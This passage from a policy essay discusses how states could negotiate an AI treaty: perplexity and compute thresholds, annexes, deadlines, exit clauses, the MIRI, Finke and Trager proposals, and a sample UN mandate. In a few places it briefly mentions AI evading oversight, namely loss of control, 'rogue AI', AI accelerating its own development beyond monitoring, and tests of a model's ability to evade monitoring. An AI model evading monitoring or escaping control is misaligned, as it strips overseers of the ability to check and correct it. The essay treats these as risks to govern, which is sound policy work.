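Even a cap applied honestly would let capabilities grow. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that, at the same perplexity, openly published reasoning models still improve about half as fast as the best such models (range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would slow progress by about half at most.

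Perplexity still has advantages. Loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete as models solved them, and Larsen and colleagues find perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They would accept it as one part of a larger set of limits. Pachocki himself named some of its weaknesses, including that it makes companies hard to compare and leaves out later training. So he and Kaplan disagree more about how much weight to give perplexity than about the facts.

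Those qualifications could easily disappear during negotiations. A secretariat that needs a definition would find a formula, published figures and an emerging common practice. Microsoft has already reported a score of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's own test data, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Once the number was in a chair's text, it would be hard to remove, and companies that had planned their training around it might also oppose a change.

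Fixing such a number early could be a serious mistake. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's data, pretraining changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although the models became far more useful. Negotiators who had chosen perplexity as their measure in 2023 would have recorded almost no progress. Limits on computing power can also become outdated. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A treaty that used that figure as the minimum for a frontier model would have missed most of them.

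The Council of Europe's negotiators replaced their chair's definition of an AI system once the OECD had agreed on a better one. A poor measure of frontier AI is therefore most likely to last if no other body has produced an alternative that governments already accept.

### Forecast: two governments write the default

The United States and China could agree on a text and then present it to other countries, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a text need not start as a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* recommends that experts from the two countries exchange testing protocols and ways to reduce risks, and suggests that a broader international framework could grow out of this. By the time other countries joined, the United States and China would already have chosen the tests.

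A text written this way would probably focus on what worries the two governments most, such as military incidents and loss of control. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that most African and other developing countries use frontier models without producing them, but may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs. These countries could refuse to ratify, but their companies and ministries would still use models that developers had tested to the American and Chinese standard.

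Companies may supply wording before either government does. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* describes proposals published by the heads of three American AI companies in June and July 2026 that together amount to a system of governance "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote". Anthropic's Dario Amodei modelled his proposal on the US aviation regulator and would require outside testing of every model above a computing threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modelled his on an industry-funded financial watchdog. A government that adopted such a plan at home would have an obvious reason to propose it abroad.

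This forecast is the least certain of the three in the near term, because the two governments have so far announced little more than channels for talks. Other countries have some power to set their own default. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to require independent audits and testing before release for access to their combined markets. These countries would have to agree among themselves before Washington and Beijing did.

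### The case for low-stakes preparation

All this may suggest that states should open formal negotiations as soon as they can. There is a strong case against that.

Rivals can't accept limits they can't check, and they can't develop ways to check them during a two-week conference. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI is worth the downsides, but they recommend work on verification technology and diplomatic options because both would be useful under a wide range of outcomes. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development before long. He argues that policymakers will use a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out good ones by then.

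Low stakes also make it easier for rivals to attend. In November 2024, Washington and Beijing agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites this as a precedent that did not end the rivalry and was not meant to. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep AI safety talks separate from export control disputes for the same reason, and would not treat the talks as arms control.

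A demanding mandate might keep the United States out of the negotiations. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the country would have to be before it could regulate its own pace. Nobody had a clear answer, and policy seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better. A government that thinks this way is likely to see any binding limit as a threat to its lead.

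The perplexity dispute supports waiting. Within two weeks of OpenAI's proposal, researchers had found errors that a treaty might have preserved for a decade. They could work quickly because Pachocki had published a blog post rather than a draft article that governments had to defend.

These arguments justify preparation, but not indefinite preparation. They hold only if more time makes the leading powers more willing to accept limits. More time might do this if their fears are partly mistaken. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American advances, about twice the present gap, so an American slowdown would slow China too. But Qian thinks anxiety about China depends more on perceived threats than on measurements. If so, better evidence may change few minds. More than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons has not settled whether new restrictions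 are needed.

Low-stakes preparation is much easier to defend when it produces something usable even if the talks fail, such as a way to verify how a data centre is using its chips, than when it enters a sixth year of discussing principles.

### Tools for keeping choices open

A without-prejudice clause records that working from a text does not commit a state to its content. This protects the state's legal position and lets it discuss an idea without endorsing it, but it does not make the text easier to change later. For example, GATT's Final Act included such a clause, and GATT still replaced the planned trade organization.

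Rules for reopening agreed wording directly affect how hard it is to change. The law of the sea conference used such a rule to make changes harder, but negotiators could instead let a fifth of the participants reopen any passage once, before a fixed date. A threshold set too low would let one unhappy group undo every bargain, while one set too high would again leave the first draft in place. Limiting each request to a single passage would make retaliation against unrelated clauses somewhat harder, though a government could still find allies and file its own request.

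Technical annexes let the parties update numbers without renegotiating the treaty. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a vote that binds all of them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state must ratify. An AI treaty could put its definition of a large training run in an annex and its duty to report in the main text. Some governments will hesitate to accept duties that others can tighten later, and parliaments may object to ratifying a number that can change. Whoever advises on the annex also gains a lot of influence.

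A decision deadline requires the parent body to either open negotiations or end the talks on a set date, rather than study the issue for another year. The Korea Times recommends binding rules once the evidence and the political will are clear, but without a deadline any government can say they are not clear yet. States that work by consensus can still agree to postpone the deadline. If they do vote, supporters of a treaty may lose both the treaty and the forum for discussing it.

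An expiry date on a mandate works only if states cannot simply renew the mandate, as they did in the autonomous weapons talks. Requiring governments to vote on renewal and name the points still open would at least make them explain why they need another year. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that if a treaty's limits have an expiry date, developers who expect them to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race ahead afterwards.

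Interim measures reduce risk while states negotiate, and companies have begun to take some on their own. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, although smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

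Outsiders cannot check either promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. States could address this by agreeing on interim reporting with outside inspectors. A successful interim measure can still remove the pressure to finish the treaty, so it also needs an end date.

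An exit clause makes joining a treaty less risky. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the other parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Article 62 permits withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions, including that the parties did not foresee the change. A government would have trouble arguing this about rapid AI progress, since the negotiators would have discussed it.

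Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms control and environmental agreements and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. These terms mostly regulate how a single state can leave. Several require the state to cite extraordinary events that endanger its supreme interests, but the state itself judges whether events meet that test. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many parties still do not accept that its withdrawal was valid. The treaty banning nuclear weapons is stricter, requiring 12 months' notice and barring exit during an armed conflict, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

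### Building up to a halt in stages

Three recent proposals combine these tools in different ways. The most restrictive comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover new training runs of a size that companies already carry out. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

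Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept this soon. They present the full agreement as an end goal, to be reached in stages that start from present conditions. Governments that would refuse a halt today might take a smaller first step, and experience with inspections could make the next one less frightening.

Staging also means the process can stop at several points. If each stage needs a new consensus, a state that opposes the final goal can accept the first stage and then ask for more study, much as in the autonomous weapons talks. Negotiators could reduce that risk by having each stage begin on a fixed date unless a large majority votes to postpone it, though many governments would find such an agreement harder to sign.

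Delay is also a problem. According to the plan, the longer states wait, the more likely it becomes that hardware will spread and that AI will speed up its own development, either of which could make monitoring impossible. The parties could change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and only a small number of them would need to agree. The first members of the governing council would be the United States and China. This would make the treaty quick to update, but it would also write into the rules the outcome already forecast, in which two governments set the default.

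### Limits first, exit conditions later

Finke's plan assumes a milder treaty, in which NATO's members and China agree to cap the computing power used for training. They would put the cap into force immediately and leave open the conditions for raising it. A new organisation would have five years to propose those conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

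By contrast, the members of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer first agreed to study the problem and imposed binding cuts only later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for this approach.

Opponents of a treaty usually benefit from delay. Finke's plan would change this by putting limits first. The cap would apply during the talks, so opponents would want to finish them.

That incentive weakens as the fifth year approaches. An extension needs agreement, so a state that wants the cap gone could reject both the new conditions and the extension and let the treaty expire. That fallback would favour it, as in the agenda-setting model described earlier. Negotiators could make the cap continue unless a majority ended it, but states would then have less control over when the cap stopped binding them. Finke ranks preserving that control above everything except an accurate judgement of the risk,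 because a state that feels trapped may break the treaty.

Finke would also let any party leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond. If data centres could be built faster, four months' notice would be too long. If no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

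### Trager's alternative to a treaty

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, thinks a binding treaty on the pace of AI is unlikely for now. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026) proposes an international body that would set safety standards, which states would then write into their own laws. The body would rate countries on whether they had done so, and members would trade AI technology only with those that qualified.

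His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It examines whether a country's laws and regulators are adequate, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a black list. Banks then avoid listed countries for fear of fines and lost business. The body has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

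For AI, the pressure would come from countries in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Trager thinks governments could set up the body within months and that the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. The new body could also change its rules quickly, as the anti-money-laundering body did when it adopted standards on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

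This would avoid much of the delay in the timeline above, because nobody would have to wait for ratifications. But it would also make absorption the normal method. About 160 jurisdictions have committed to the financial standards without being full members of the body that writes them. They faced the threat of losing access to banks if they did not follow these "voluntary" standards. Countries that use AI but do not produce it could be in the same position.

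The comparison also has limits. It is easier to check whether a law requires companies to report AI incidents than whether they actually report them. Trager's plan depends on the cooperation of developers and the firms that supply computing power, because it would collect data from them. Banks obey the financial standards partly because they need access to dollars, and it is unclear whether smaller suppliers would dare to use their part of the chip industry against the United States. The aviation and shipping organisations that Trager also cites as models are both based on treaties, so his proposed body might eventually need one too.

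### A sample mandate

The following paragraph shows how states could combine these tools in a General Assembly resolution on the training-run reporting treaty. The numbers in brackets refer to the explanations that follow the paragraph.

> The General Assembly establishes a committee, open to all Member States, to negotiate a legally binding treaty on the reporting of large AI training runs and serious AI incidents, and leaves the committee to decide whether the treaty covers military systems [1]. The committee shall begin by 1 March 2028 and submit a complete text by 1 September 2029 [2]. It shall seek consensus and, if its Chair finds that all efforts have failed, shall decide by two thirds of the members present and voting [3]. Every text written before the first session is a proposal without prejudice to any State's position [4]. One fifth of the members may reopen any agreed passage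 once, until 1 June 2029 [5]. The committee shall place thresholds and methods of measurement in annexes that the parties shall review every year and may change by a two-thirds vote [6]. The Assembly invites States to share reports of serious incidents from 1 March 2028 until the treaty enters into force or until 31 December 2031, whichever is earlier [7]. The committee shall include terms for withdrawal in the treaty [8]. This mandate ends on 31 December 2029 unless the Assembly renews it by recorded vote and lists the questions still open [9].

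1. "Negotiate" and "legally binding" settle two points that the autonomous weapons talks left open. The clause does not exclude military systems, because exclusions like the one in the Berlin Mandate are hard to undo. Some military powers may refuse to attend for that reason.
2. The dates leave 18 months for drafting, somewhat less than the Council of Europe needed. A deadline makes delay visible, but it also gives a state that is willing to wait some power over those that are not.
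3. A vote removes the single-state veto. The committee still has a reason to look for consensus, because outvoted states can stay out of the treaty.
4. Here the mandate protects states that had no part in earlier drafts, whether these come from Washington and Beijing, a company or the G20. The committee could still choose one of those drafts as its starting point.
5. A fifth of 193 members is 39 states, enough to prevent one government from holding up the text alone. The June date leaves three months to repair any bargain that comes apart.
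6. Perplexity, computing power or a better measure could all go into an annex, and the parties could drop one without touching the duty to report. If they want several measures at once, IT之家 lists some that Kaplan prefers, including tests of a model's ability to evade monitoring and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research.
7. Governments would gain practice with incident reports before the treaty applies. "Invites" creates no duty, so the reports may be patchy. The end date keeps the voluntary system from quietly becoming permanent.
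8. The mandate does not fix the length of notice or the permitted reasons for leaving, because both should depend on how strict the treaty turns out to be. A duty to report needs a less generous exit than a ban on training.
9. If the committee fails, governments must vote in public to continue, and they must write down what they could not settle. A majority could still renew the mandate every year. It would at least have decided to.
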